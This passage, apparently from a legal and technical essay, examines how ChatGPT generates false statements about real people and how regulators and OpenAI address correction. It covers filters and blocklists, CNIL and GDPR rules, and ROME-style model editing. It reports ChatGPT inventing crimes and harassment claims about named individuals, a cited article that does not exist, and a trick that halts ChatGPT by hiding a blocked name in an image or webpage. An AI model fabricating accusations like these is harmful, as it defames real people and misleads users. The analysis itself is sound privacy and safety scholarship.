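OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on nine categories of question, including history, maths, code and business, but none covered facts about individuals. GPT-4 answered about 70% to 80% of questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. The regulators took this to mean that between 20% and 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and the subject. OpenAI objected that the tests measured neither ChatGPT's overall accuracy nor its accuracy about people.

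That objection was fair, but OpenAI had nothing better to offer. When asked for any analysis of statements about people, it cited a study that found a 3% hallucination rate for ChatGPT, apparently the same study it had cited to the Garante. The models in that study had to summarise a document, so the result shows how often ChatGPT adds something false to a text it has been given. It reveals very little about how accurately ChatGPT answers a question like "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", where there may be no text to work from.

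OpenAI eventually confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated about individuals. The regulators note in a footnote that OpenAI had, as an exception, run evaluations to address false criminal claims about certain people, but they don't give the results. If OpenAI ran those evaluations before Holmen typed in his name, it would struggle to argue in Dublin that an invented conviction was unforeseeable.

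Partly because of the missing measurements, the regulators separately found that OpenAI had not been accountable for the personal information it controlled. They quoted one of OpenAI's co-founders on the launch of ChatGPT: "Our biggest concern was around factuality, because the model likes to fabricate things." OpenAI did not dispute the quotation but thought the regulators should not rely on it.

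### The regulators' own tests

The laboratory tests did not produce an error rate either. The testers looked mainly at how much users could learn about the reliability of an answer, and found that they could learn little. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, below the prompt box and away from the answer. Some answers included caveats, for example about the date of the model's last update, but these could appear in the first response of a conversation and not in later ones.

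In one test, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had worked on a particular research project, and it repeated the claim when the testers asked it to confirm it. This is more worrying than the size of the type, because many users would probably start by asking the chatbot to check itself.

GPT-3.5 never gave sources. GPT-4 gave links only when it had searched the web, and whether it searched depended on the question. The regulators welcomed the links but noted that GPT-4 with search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 in response to the same questions. Search may therefore make answers about a private person more accurate but also more revealing.

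### Error rates in newer models

OpenAI responded to the regulators' preliminary report with figures for later models. The first set came from PersonQA, a collection of questions and publicly available facts about people. Without web access, accuracy ranged from 15.5% for gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, to 70% for GPT-4.5. The average was 41%, which the regulators called relatively low.

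OpenAI then pointed to much better results for GPT-5-Thinking, the version of GPT-5 meant for harder problems. The table also includes one result for that model from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model and its safety tests.

| Test | What it counts | Without web | With web |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA (average of several older models) | Correct answers to questions about people | 41% right | not given |
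| FActScore (GPT-5-Thinking) | False claims in short biographies of notable people | 3.7% wrong | 1.0% wrong |
| LongFact Objects (GPT-5-Thinking) | False claims in detailed answers about people, places and other specific things | 1.4% wrong | 0.8% wrong |
| SimpleQA (GPT-5-Thinking) | Answers to short factual questions on many subjects | 55% right, 40% wrong | not given |

The figures of 41% and more than 96% can't be read as a rise in accuracy about people, because results depend heavily on the test used. The same model, also without web access, has an error rate of 3.7% on one test and 40% on another.

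One reason is that the tests score different units. PersonQA and SimpleQA score whole answers to specific questions. For FActScore and LongFact, OpenAI had another of its models, o3, list every relevant factual claim in a response and check each one on the web. The error rate is the share of claims that are false. If a biography contains 30 claims and the errors are independent, a rate of 3.7% gives about a two in three chance of at least one false claim, such as an invented conviction. At 1.0%, the chance is about one in four.

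The tests also differ in who chooses the facts. A model generating a biography can keep to facts that are common in its training data, but a customer who asks for Oste's birthday may be asking for a fact that isn't in that data.

PersonQA's accuracy figures may also make the older models look worse than they were, because declining to answer can lower a model's accuracy without the model saying anything false. OpenAI describes both PersonQA and SimpleQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. Yet on SimpleQA a smaller version of GPT-5 scored 22% for accuracy and 26% for hallucinations, which makes sense only if it left about half the questions unanswered. An older model, o4-mini, scored 24% for accuracy and 75% for hallucinations. The smaller GPT-5 is therefore far safer for someone in Holmen's position, despite its similar accuracy. The regulators quote only accuracy for PersonQA, so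 their figures do not show how many of the remaining responses were false.

The GPT-5 biographies were of notable people, so the results don't give an error rate for people who aren't well known. The biographies also came from GPT-5-Thinking, whereas a faster model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions in ChatGPT. On prompts typical of real conversations, with browsing on, gpt-5-main's hallucination rate was 26% lower than its predecessor's, and GPT-5-Thinking's was 65% lower than its own predecessor's. An automated grader produced these comparisons. Human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims, and OpenAI thought the grader was usually right when they disagreed.

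OpenAI also chose which results to publish. In Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company says the website where the PersonQA results first appeared shares "a subset" of its safety evaluations. The 2025 rates also probably overstate how often ChatGPT is wrong today, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out more than a year after the one for GPT-5.

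### What the accuracy breach consisted of

The regulators agreed that the law does not require every statement about a person to be correct. They found that OpenAI had not given users enough information to judge whether an answer was accurate enough for their purpose. OpenAI had not prominently warned users about inaccuracy, established how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people were, or consistently told users to check answers, and it often gave no sources to check them against.

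All of this concerns what users could know about the errors. The regulators did not say what error rate would be too high. This approach makes sense because users know whether they are drafting a birthday invitation or screening tenants, and OpenAI cannot tell. But the person harmed by a false statement is often not the user. PIPEDA requires the information itself to be accurate enough, and telling users that 41% of answers about people are right would not have made the story about Holmen more accurate.

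The regulators criticised the use of social media and discussion forums as training data. These sources contain a lot of opinion and rumour about other people, and the regulators considered them not well suited to a model that answers factual questions. OpenAI has since built a tool that masks names and other identifying details of private individuals before training. This should reduce the errors a model copies from forums, but it may do little to stop the model inventing facts, because masking also keeps it from learning true facts about these people.

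Among other things, the regulators recommended that OpenAI measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people, display the result in a conspicuous notice, and link a source for each piece of personal information. They also recommended that ChatGPT highlight any such information that had no source. This highlighting would have been the most useful measure to Schrems and Holmen.

OpenAI did not commit to it. Its only new promise on accuracy was to link to its help article "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?" in a blog post for Canadians. The regulators wrote that web search "does not fully address our concerns" about inaccuracy, because it is not always active. The federal office still found this part of the complaint conditionally resolved.

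### Correction and deletion

All four laws let people challenge the accuracy of their information and have it amended. OpenAI told the regulators that it first verifies that the information relates to the person asking, then checks whether ChatGPT outputs it. The person has to supply links to the conversations and enough detail to show the error. OpenAI then considers factors such as whether the person is a public figure. If it accepts that the statement is false, it uses further training and then a block, the same sequence it had described to the Garante.

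The regulators accepted that it may be "almost impossible" to guarantee that a false statement will never come back, and that blocking may be the only alternative. They still found OpenAI in breach over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because it did nothing for people when it could not verify their link to the information, and gave no evidence of how many requests failed for that reason.

By the end of the investigation, OpenAI could make ChatGPT search the web when a prompt concerned someone who had asked for a correction. It could also block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest. Schrems needed this second ability in 2024, when OpenAI's filter could only block everything about him. The federal office concluded that people now have "an adequate mechanism" for correcting what ChatGPT outputs about them.

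Deletion has a weaker legal basis in Canada. Only Quebec gives people an explicit right to have information deleted, if it is out of date or the purpose of the file does not justify keeping it. Elsewhere, organisations' duty to delete information follows indirectly from the right to withdraw consent and from limits on how long they may keep information. OpenAI said it could not remove a person's data from an existing model, so it blocks the data in ChatGPT's answers and leaves them out of future training.

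OpenAI may refuse a removal request if the person is a public figure. It decides this by their presence on the internet, and generally by whether they have a Wikipedia page. The regulators did not get enough evidence to judge whether this process is appropriate or effective. It seems crude, because some people have a Wikipedia page due to one event many years ago, which may have little to do with the detail they want removed.

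The four offices had recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models of personal information collected without consent, or demonstrate why it could not. This became much less necessary because OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and confirmed that it had not built its current models on them, though it kept the raw, unfiltered data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted a mechanism that covers "the outputs and training datasets" but does not change the weights of a model in use, an outcome that noyb would presumably reject.

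### People whose identity OpenAI cannot verify

Even with the new tools, OpenAI must first link the information to the person who complains. It does this mainly through an email address or telephone number, but it can use other specific, verifiable details. When someone with a common name asks for access to the training data and has no such detail, OpenAI will say only whether the name appears there, and will not correct or block anything for them. The regulators expected that verification would often be impossible, and OpenAI gave them no figure for how often.

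The federal office plays down the problem in the part of the report on access. It reasons that if OpenAI cannot uniquely associate a passage with an individual, the passage may not be that individual's personal information, so the risk to privacy is limited. This is plausible for training data, since a forum post that mentions only "John Smith" could be about any of thousands of people.

It works much less well for ChatGPT's answers. Suppose ChatGPT states that John Smith, a piano tuner in Red Deer, Alberta, went bankrupt in 2019. OpenAI may have no email address or telephone number that connects this sentence to the man who complains. But anyone in Red Deer who needs a piano tuned can identify him from his job and town, and he is worried about what readers will think of him.

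OpenAI has reason to be careful, because another John Smith might really have gone bankrupt, and a dishonest one could try to suppress a true report by claiming that it is false. Blocking the name would also remove every other John Smith from ChatGPT's answers. These are good objections to blocking the name, but weaker objections to blocking the statement. OpenAI could search for any source that mentions a bankrupt piano tuner called John Smith. If it found none, it could stop ChatGPT from repeating the claim without deciding which John Smith had written in or affecting any other John Smith. Holmen, whose full name is unusual, might well have passed OpenAI's check. People with common names have more trouble passing it, and a model can also confuse them with someone else more easily.

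### Why the federal office called the matter resolved

"Well-founded" means the office upheld the complaint. "Conditionally resolved" means the office considers the company's measures and promises sufficient, provided the company carries them out. OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it had mostly complied with the law, but negotiated further commitments.

The federal office says it interpreted PIPEDA pragmatically and flexibly, balancing privacy against businesses' need to use personal information. It gave weight to the new masking tool, the public's greater familiarity with AI since 2022, and the retirement of the old models. These factors mainly reduce concerns about how OpenAI collects data. The public's familiarity with AI does not make ChatGPT's statements about people more accurate, although it may make readers a little slower to believe false ones.

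In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026), federal commissioner Philippe Dufresne concluded that the measures would address the concerns under federal law and promised to keep monitoring the company. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026), Teresa Scassa calls the outcome "a negotiated solution to a thorny problem". She sees value in a settlement that secures the company's cooperation and probably avoids a lawsuit, especially under a statute she considers badly out of date. Her defence is reasonable, since OpenAI developed better tools during the investigation, while the European complaints about false statements have yet to produce a decision.

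The provinces were less satisfied because of consent and retention, not accuracy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists the complaint as unresolved in Alberta and British Columbia, whose laws require a form of consent that OpenAI cannot obtain for pages it collects from the web. Correcting false statements more effectively would not change that. Quebec treated consent and retention as unresolved, and individual rights, including correction, as conditionally resolved.

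The main weakness of the federal outcome is that it relies heavily on OpenAI's own account. The regulators had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but OpenAI applied the new measures only to later models, which the regulators did not assess. They considered the web search for correction requests, the blocking of single details and the masking tool based on information from OpenAI, including its internal evaluations of the masking tool. OpenAI stated that the searches effectively deal with the risk of inaccurate answers, but the report contains no test of this claim.

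Such a test would not need access to OpenAI's systems. The regulators could recruit volunteers about whom ChatGPT makes false statements, including some with common names, and have them ask for corrections. The regulators could then ask ChatGPT the same questions repeatedly over several months, with search on and off. OpenAI must send the offices quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments, the last of which was due in November 2026. None of those commitments concerns how well it corrects ChatGPT's answers.

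## Correcting answers without changing the weights

The correction tools that Canada's federal privacy office accepted change ChatGPT's answers but not the model's weights. Reddit users had already come across one such tool in late November 2024, when they noticed that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, then erase it and display "I'm unable to produce a response". Within days, people had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

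Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's interface for software developers, so the block was in the ChatGPT product, not the model.

### The people behind the names

In early 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, that ChatGPT listed him among the people found guilty in a bribery scandal. The scandal, which took place between 1999 and 2004, involved Hood's former employer, Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. According to his lawyers, Hood was the one who reported the bribes and was never charged (Fortune, 2023).

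The answer named the right man, company and scandal but got Hood's role wrong. News reports about the case put his name close to words such as "bribery" and "convicted", so the weights probably linked him to the crime in some way.

Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the error, and accounts of what followed differ. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported that OpenAI quietly settled and agreed to remove the false content. The Courier, a regional newspaper, reported that Hood dropped the case because the company's changes had reduced the damages he could expect, and a trial was no longer worth the cost. According to the newspaper, OpenAI corrected the description of Hood's role in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when asked about his past. By December 2024, ChatGPT ended any conversation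 in which his name appeared. This prevented it from repeating the false bribery story, but also from telling users that Hood had exposed the bribery.

ChatGPT made an allegation of sexual harassment against Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, that seems to have had no basis. A lawyer in California had asked it, as part of a research study, for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal and named a real law prof* (2023) reports that the list included Turley and alleged that he had tried to touch a student on a class trip to Alaska. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article from March 2018 that does not exist. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* adds that Turley has never taken students on a trip to Alaska or anywhere else,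 that nobody has accused him of harassing a student, and that the answer placed him at the wrong university.

OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and it lifted that block within days. It would not discuss the other names. A spokesman said only that ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people "to protect their privacy", according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024).

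The list followed no rule that outsiders could work out. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. He complained to The New York Times that academics could be falsely accused and then "effectively erased". Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, said he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him. Scorza, an Italian lawyer who was on the Garante's board at the time, had apparently asked to be excluded. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* links the block on his name to a deletion request he made under the GDPR. But ChatGPT answered normally when Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, an American who was suing OpenAI for defamation.

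### Blocking a name

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, when OpenAI cannot correct a false statement about someone by further training, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. One filter checks users' prompts against the list and another checks ChatGPT's answers. A match in either stops the response.

Blocking Arve Hjalmar Holmen's name would work whatever crime the model might invent about him. But a block has to cover answers as well as prompts, because the prompt that led to the accusation against Turley asked for a list of scholars without naming him.

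The filter matches strings of characters, so it can miss a person who is referred to in another way. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) noted that ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", a film producer whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild. A filter for "Brian Hood" would presumably miss a question about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire", and if the answer also called him "the mayor", the whole bribery story could reach a reader unfiltered. OpenAI could add nicknames, initials and misspellings to the list, but each addition would also block more harmless text.

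People can also exploit a block to disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name "David Mayer" in barely legible type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website's owner could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

People who share the name bear most of the burden. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 people are named John Smith and that ChatGPT falsely states that one of them, a piano tuner in Red Deer, went bankrupt. Each month 20 people ask about the piano tuner, and five of them get the false story. Half of the 5,000 John Smiths use ChatGPT and type their own name into four prompts a month, mostly for letters and job applications, which makes 10,000 prompts. Other people ask about each of the other 4,999 John Smiths once a month, which adds about 5,000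 prompts.

A block on the name would prevent five false answers a month but also stop about 15,000 harmless exchanges, or 3,000 for every false answer. If the piano tuner were the only person with his name, the block would stop 15 harmless answers and his own four prompts, or about four for every false answer. A blocklist is therefore a terrible remedy for someone with a common name like John Smith, but a tolerable one for someone with an unusual name.

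A narrower rule could block only answers that contain both "John Smith" and a word such as "bankrupt". If 30 answers a month contain both, the rule would block the five false ones and 25 others, some of which may be true reports about a different John Smith. Requiring the word "piano" as well would let most of the 25 through. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that we need ways to make shared names unique, and adding a second detail like this is one way.

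Without such a detail, people who share a name can be mistaken for one another. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used the name David Mayer as an alias. The New York Times reports that a theatre professor of that name in Manchester, who died in 2023 at the age of 94, spent his last years dealing with frozen payments and disrupted travel. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to ChatGPT's block on the name.

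### Blocking a single detail

OpenAI has a newer tool for blocking one item of information about a public figure, so ChatGPT could leave out Max Schrems's birthday and still describe his lawsuits.

Recognising the detail is the difficult part, and the Canadian regulators' report doesn't describe how OpenAI's tool does it. A rule against any birth date for Schrems would catch every wrong guess and the correct date. But a user could still ask how old he was when he founded noyb, or what his star sign is. To catch those questions, OpenAI would need a second model to classify sentences by their meaning, and that model would also make mistakes.

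False accusations are harder to filter than dates. "Hood was convicted of bribery" and "Hood was never convicted of bribery" share nearly all their words, so a keyword rule would block both or neither. To separate them, software would have to work out who did what in the scandal, which ChatGPT's original answer got wrong.

The regulators describe the tool only for public figures, as a way to balance their privacy against the public's interest in everything else about them. A private person such as Marit Oste can have as good a reason to want it. If OpenAI limits detail blocking to public figures, she would get a worse remedy than Schrems.

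### Making the model search first

One of OpenAI's measures is to search the web before answering questions about someone who has asked for a correction. It is the only measure that can replace a false statement with a true one. It also doesn't require OpenAI to predict which wrong dates the model might generate for Oste, and other people with her name can still use ChatGPT.

A search helps only if the web contains a good page about the person, and Holmen had kept out of the public eye. If the search finds someone else with the same name, the answer may attribute that person's bankruptcy, for example, to the person the user asked about, and cite a source that makes the error look reliable.

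A web page can also be about the right person and still contain false statements. An online article quoted Binns, the Oxford computer scientist, on whether an AI avatar could replace the late actor Robbie Coltrane in films. He had never said any of it, and the website was full of AI-generated text. A chatbot that found the page could have cited it as a source for the invented quotation. OpenAI warns in its help pages that removing information from ChatGPT's responses does not remove it from other websites, so the person still has to pursue each publisher separately.

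OpenAI describes the search as a response to prompts about the person, but the false claim about Turley came from a prompt about sexual harassment by legal scholars in general. To catch such cases, ChatGPT would have to detect a listed name in its draft answer and search before displaying the answer. This is technically possible, since the output filter already checks draft answers for names, but OpenAI did not describe its tool as working this way.

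### Copies that the company does not run

All three tools are part of the software around the model, so they do not come with open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b and Llama, which people download and run themselves. If Hood persuaded a developer to fix its own chatbot, the downloaded copies would still associate him with bribery.

A milder form of the same problem arises in products that other businesses build on OpenAI's models through its developer interface. The blocked names worked normally through that interface in 2024. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) does not apply to content that OpenAI processes for those businesses, so someone who finds a false statement in another firm's app may have to complain to that firm, which cannot change the weights either.

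### The comparison with search engines

EU law already has a remedy that hides information without deleting it. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices about the forced sale of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In 2014 the CJEU held in *Google Spain* (C-131/12) that he could require Google to remove the links from the results for his name, even if the newspaper was entitled to keep the notices online.

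Google could keep the newspaper pages in its index and show them to people who searched for something else. The remedy therefore covered only Google's responses to one kind of query, and the court considered this enough to protect him. An AI company can argue that a filter on questions about Hood gives him the same protection.

The comparison is less favourable to a block on a whole name, because Google removes only a particular link from the results for a name and leaves the results about other people who share it. Google can identify the link by its web address, but a sentence in a chatbot's answer has no address, so the chatbot's company has to identify it by its content. Detail blocking is therefore much closer to *Google Spain* than the 2024 blocklist was.

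The notices about Costeja González were also true. He wanted people to stop finding them, not to have them corrected, so the case is a precedent for erasure and objection but offers little guidance on rectification.

The CJEU dealt with disputed facts in *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20), decided in December 2022. Two people connected with a group of investment companies asked Google to remove links to articles that criticised the companies' business model and, they said, contained false claims. Google refused because it could not tell whether the claims were true.

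The court held that the person making the request must show that the information, or a more than minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. The person need only provide evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, and does not need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. If the evidence is good enough, the search engine must remove the link. It does not have to investigate, and if the inaccuracy isn't obvious, it can refuse and leave the question to a regulator or a court. Once it learns of such proceedings, it must add a warning about them to its results.

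The judges also held that freedom of expression and information does not include a right to spread or receive the inaccurate part. This holding weakens the position of any company that defends a false statement about a politician by invoking the public's right to be informed.

OpenAI's procedure resembles this rule. The person has to supply the evidence, and OpenAI states on its help page that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Supplying evidence would have been hard for Turley, who learned of the accusation from an email and would have needed a link to someone else's conversation.

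*TU and RE* spares Google an investigation because someone else wrote the article. Google has no access to the author's sources, and the author has a right to be heard. When ChatGPT invents a class trip, there is no author to protect, and OpenAI can check more easily than Turley whether anything in its search results or training data supports the claim. If *TU and RE* applies to chatbots, regulators should at least treat a false accusation as manifestly inaccurate when the person has credibly denied it and the company can find no source for it.

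### When the French regulator accepts a filter

France's regulator, CNIL, has given the most detailed official answer on when a filter is enough. It first published its recommendation in February 2025, according to The National Law Review. The English version, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), applies the GDPR's rights to training data and to models that are not anonymous. In CNIL's view, large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous. CNIL thus rejects Hamburg's thesis, but it allows companies to take cost and technical difficulty into account.

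When someone makes a request, CNIL wants developers of generative AI to test the model with selected prompts to see whether it has retained data about that person. If a developer cannot rule that out, it should tell the person. It should also say whether it has changed only the training data or the model as well.

CNIL considers retraining the most effective way to change a model. A company can collect requests and handle them together in its next round of training. If that round would come after the GDPR's deadline for a response, the company can use an output filter in the meantime. When retraining would be disproportionate, even permanently, CNIL accepts output filters, provided the company shows that they are "sufficiently effective and robust (i.e. they cannot be circumvented)".

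Whether retraining is disproportionate depends on its cost and on the harm to the person. CNIL says a developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure from a model that properly informs users about that person's role, because retraining is so expensive. As an example of harm to weigh against that cost, it describes someone who objects because a model wrongly attributes a crime to them or presents them as dead. People in Hood's position can also seek erasure this way, since a successful objection is a ground for it.

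Taken literally, the condition that nobody can circumvent the filter rules out every filter that looks for names, since users can always describe a person without naming them. CNIL presumably means that ordinary users should not be able to get round the filter easily. OpenAI's 2024 blocklist would have had difficulty meeting even this weaker condition.

CNIL also prefers general rules to a "blacklist" of people who have exercised their rights. Software could, for example, detect and replace names in any answer. A blacklist can reveal who is on it, as happened in 2024 when ChatGPT users assembled OpenAI's list by trying names. A general rule also protects people who don't know about the false statement made about them. But CNIL recommends replacing names only where the system isn't meant to produce personal data, which suits a coding assistant. ChatGPT, which many people use to look others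 up, would need either a different general rule, such as declining to answer about private individuals, or a blacklist.

When other organisations run a model, CNIL says the developer should give them the means to apply filters. It also says the developer should provide updated versions, if necessary with a contract that forbids the use of old ones, and encourage people to delete earlier copies. This may work for a few hundred business customers, but nobody can enforce it against everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

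Retraining may not correct a false statement if the training data was already accurate, which CNIL's ranking does not take into account. The articles about Hood, like Oste's newspaper profile, contained nothing to correct, so a model retrained on them could make the same mistake. Removing them would also remove the evidence that Hood was innocent. For an invented statement, a search when the question is asked may well work better than very expensive retraining.

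### Whether suppression counts as rectification

The text of the GDPR gives critics of filters a good argument. Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate data *rectified*, and an error message doesn't correct a wrong birth date. The GDPR treats hiding data as a form of restriction, and Recital 67 lists making data "unavailable to users" as one way to restrict processing. Under Article 18, the person can demand restriction, but the company has no general right to choose it for them. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced listed "rectification, erasure or blocking" side by side, so European legislators have long distinguished correcting data from blocking it.

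On this view, OpenAI also claims more discretion in its privacy policy than Article 16 allows. The company promises to consider correction requests "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models", but Article 16 contains no exception for models that are hard to correct.

The reply is that these rights protect people from what others learn about them, and others learn from the model's answers rather than its weights. If an answer gives Oste's real birthday, the data that the customer received are accurate, whatever the model would have generated without the search. If the wrong date was only a guess, Recital 67 is irrelevant, because the company has no stored entry to hide. *Google Spain* supports this reply on erasure, since Google met its obligation without deleting anything from its index.

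The reply is convincing for a search that reliably produces the right answer, because for Oste's purposes that looks like rectification. It is also fairly convincing for Holmen and Turley, who want an invented crime to disappear. If the weights contain nothing specific about the crime, a filter that prevents it from appearing achieves what erasure would.

Blocking Hood's name was not an adequate correction, because he had a right to accurate data about his part in the bribery case and OpenAI's filter suppressed the truth together with the error. His is also the case in which the weights are most likely to contain a misleading association, so the problem returns whenever someone uses the model without the filter. If the unfiltered model repeatedly described him as a convict, CNIL's guidance would let OpenAI rely on a filter only while changing the model remained disproportionate. CNIL warns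 companies that, as the techniques improve, they may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

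## Editing a single fact in the weights

A company that relies on a filter has to argue that changing the model would be disproportionate. That argument is weaker if a small, cheap change to the weights would be enough. Model editing aims to replace one stated fact with another and leave the rest unchanged, which is about as close as a technique can come to the wording of Article 16. OpenAI told Canada's regulators that it tries further training before resorting to a block, but most of the published evidence comes from smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

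### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

Much of this research builds on a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion weights) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact. A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded these lists. They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" a less likely next word. Keeping the noise, they restored one list at a time to see which ones made "Seattle" more likely again.

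The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 statements. Restoring a single list in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. So when a customer asks about Marit Oste, the model seems to retrieve what it can about her when it processes the last token of her name.

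ROME changes one matrix in one of these modules. A matrix is a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another, and ROME treats this one as a store of keys and values. The key is the list that goes in, and it represents the subject. The value is the list that comes out, and it represents what the layer contributes about that subject. The edit is

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

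- W is the matrix before the edit, and W′ is the matrix after it.
- k∗ is the subject's key. ROME computes it by putting the name after 50 short random texts and averaging the results.
- v∗ is the new value. Software searches for a list that makes the desired answer probable while hardly changing how the model continues "Marit Oste is a".
- C summarises the keys of ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Together they steer the change away from directions that many other keys share.
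- L is the gap between the new value and the old one, Wk∗, divided by a single number that makes the edit come out at exactly v∗.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that L times the row is a matrix of the same size as W.

In a real model the lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let C and W both be the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. Let Oste's key k∗ be (1, 0) and the value for her true birth date, v∗, be (0, 1).

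The old value Wk∗ is (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). The divisor is 1, so L is also (−1, 1). The product L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding it to W gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). W′ maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still maps the unrelated key (0, 1) to (0, 1).

The key (0.6, 0.8) might belong to another bookbinder with a similar name. Its value was (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and is now (0, 1.4). The change of (−0.6, 0.6) is 0.6 times the change for Oste, because the two keys overlap by 0.6. Most keys in a real model probably overlap much less, and C helps, but a correction for one person can still alter what the model outputs about another. If it changed the birth date the model gives for the other bookbinder, the company would have introduced a new inaccuracy.

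A successful edit does not show that the old fact was stored in the edited matrix. ROME uses average tracing results to choose one layer per model, such as layer 6 in GPT-J, and edits that layer for every fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a successful edit as proof that the weights held false data about the person who complained.

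### How researchers score an edit

Papers use several names for the same few measures. Applied to Oste's birth date, they look like this:

| Measure | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success (efficacy, reliability) | The question used for the edit gets the new answer | "When was Marit Oste born?" |
| Generalisation | Rewordings get it too | "What is Marit Oste's date of birth?" |
| Locality (specificity) | Other facts stay as they were | Another bookbinder's birth date |
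| Portability | Conclusions change with the fact | "How old was Marit Oste on 1 January 2000?" |

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting thousands of false statements. On GPT-2 XL, it scored 100% on the statements themselves and 96.4% on rewordings of them. The score for neighbouring subjects, which should not change, fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. These measures are generous, since an edit counts as a success once the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable still. But ROME also scored 99.8% on another test, in which the new answer had to be the most probable.

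An edited model can also generate new false statements. In one test, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the edited model then described him as known for "inventing the first vaccine", which was not part of the edit. They warn that even after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. A model edited to identify Brian Hood as the man who reported the bribes might likewise invent a court appearance for him.

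### Whether the correction survives an ordinary answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. They edited one fact at a time and let the model answer freely. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier tests.

The earlier tests gave the model too much help. Many of them fed it the correct answer token by token and checked each prediction. In Oste's case, such a test would supply "12 October" and check for "1971", so it could never reveal that the model would have started with "19 May" on its own. The tests also ignored anything the model wrote beyond the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues asked an edited model when April Fools' Day ends, it answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". An evaluation that cut this off after "April 1st"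 would have counted it as correct. On Llama-3-8b, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the researchers let the model finish its answers.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found similar results with a different test set in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* They confirmed that three models gave wrong answers in nine subject areas, one of which was people, before trying to correct them. A fine-tuning method that had scored close to 100% on older tests corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the models.

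Models that generate a chain of reasoning before they answer are harder to correct. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME, on a long series of facts. It succeeded on 69% of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, but on only 46% in a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. The edited model could produce the right next token but then return to the old fact in its reasoning, or invent an explanation to reconcile the two. Many current chatbots reason in this way, which makes editing a less promising remedy for them.

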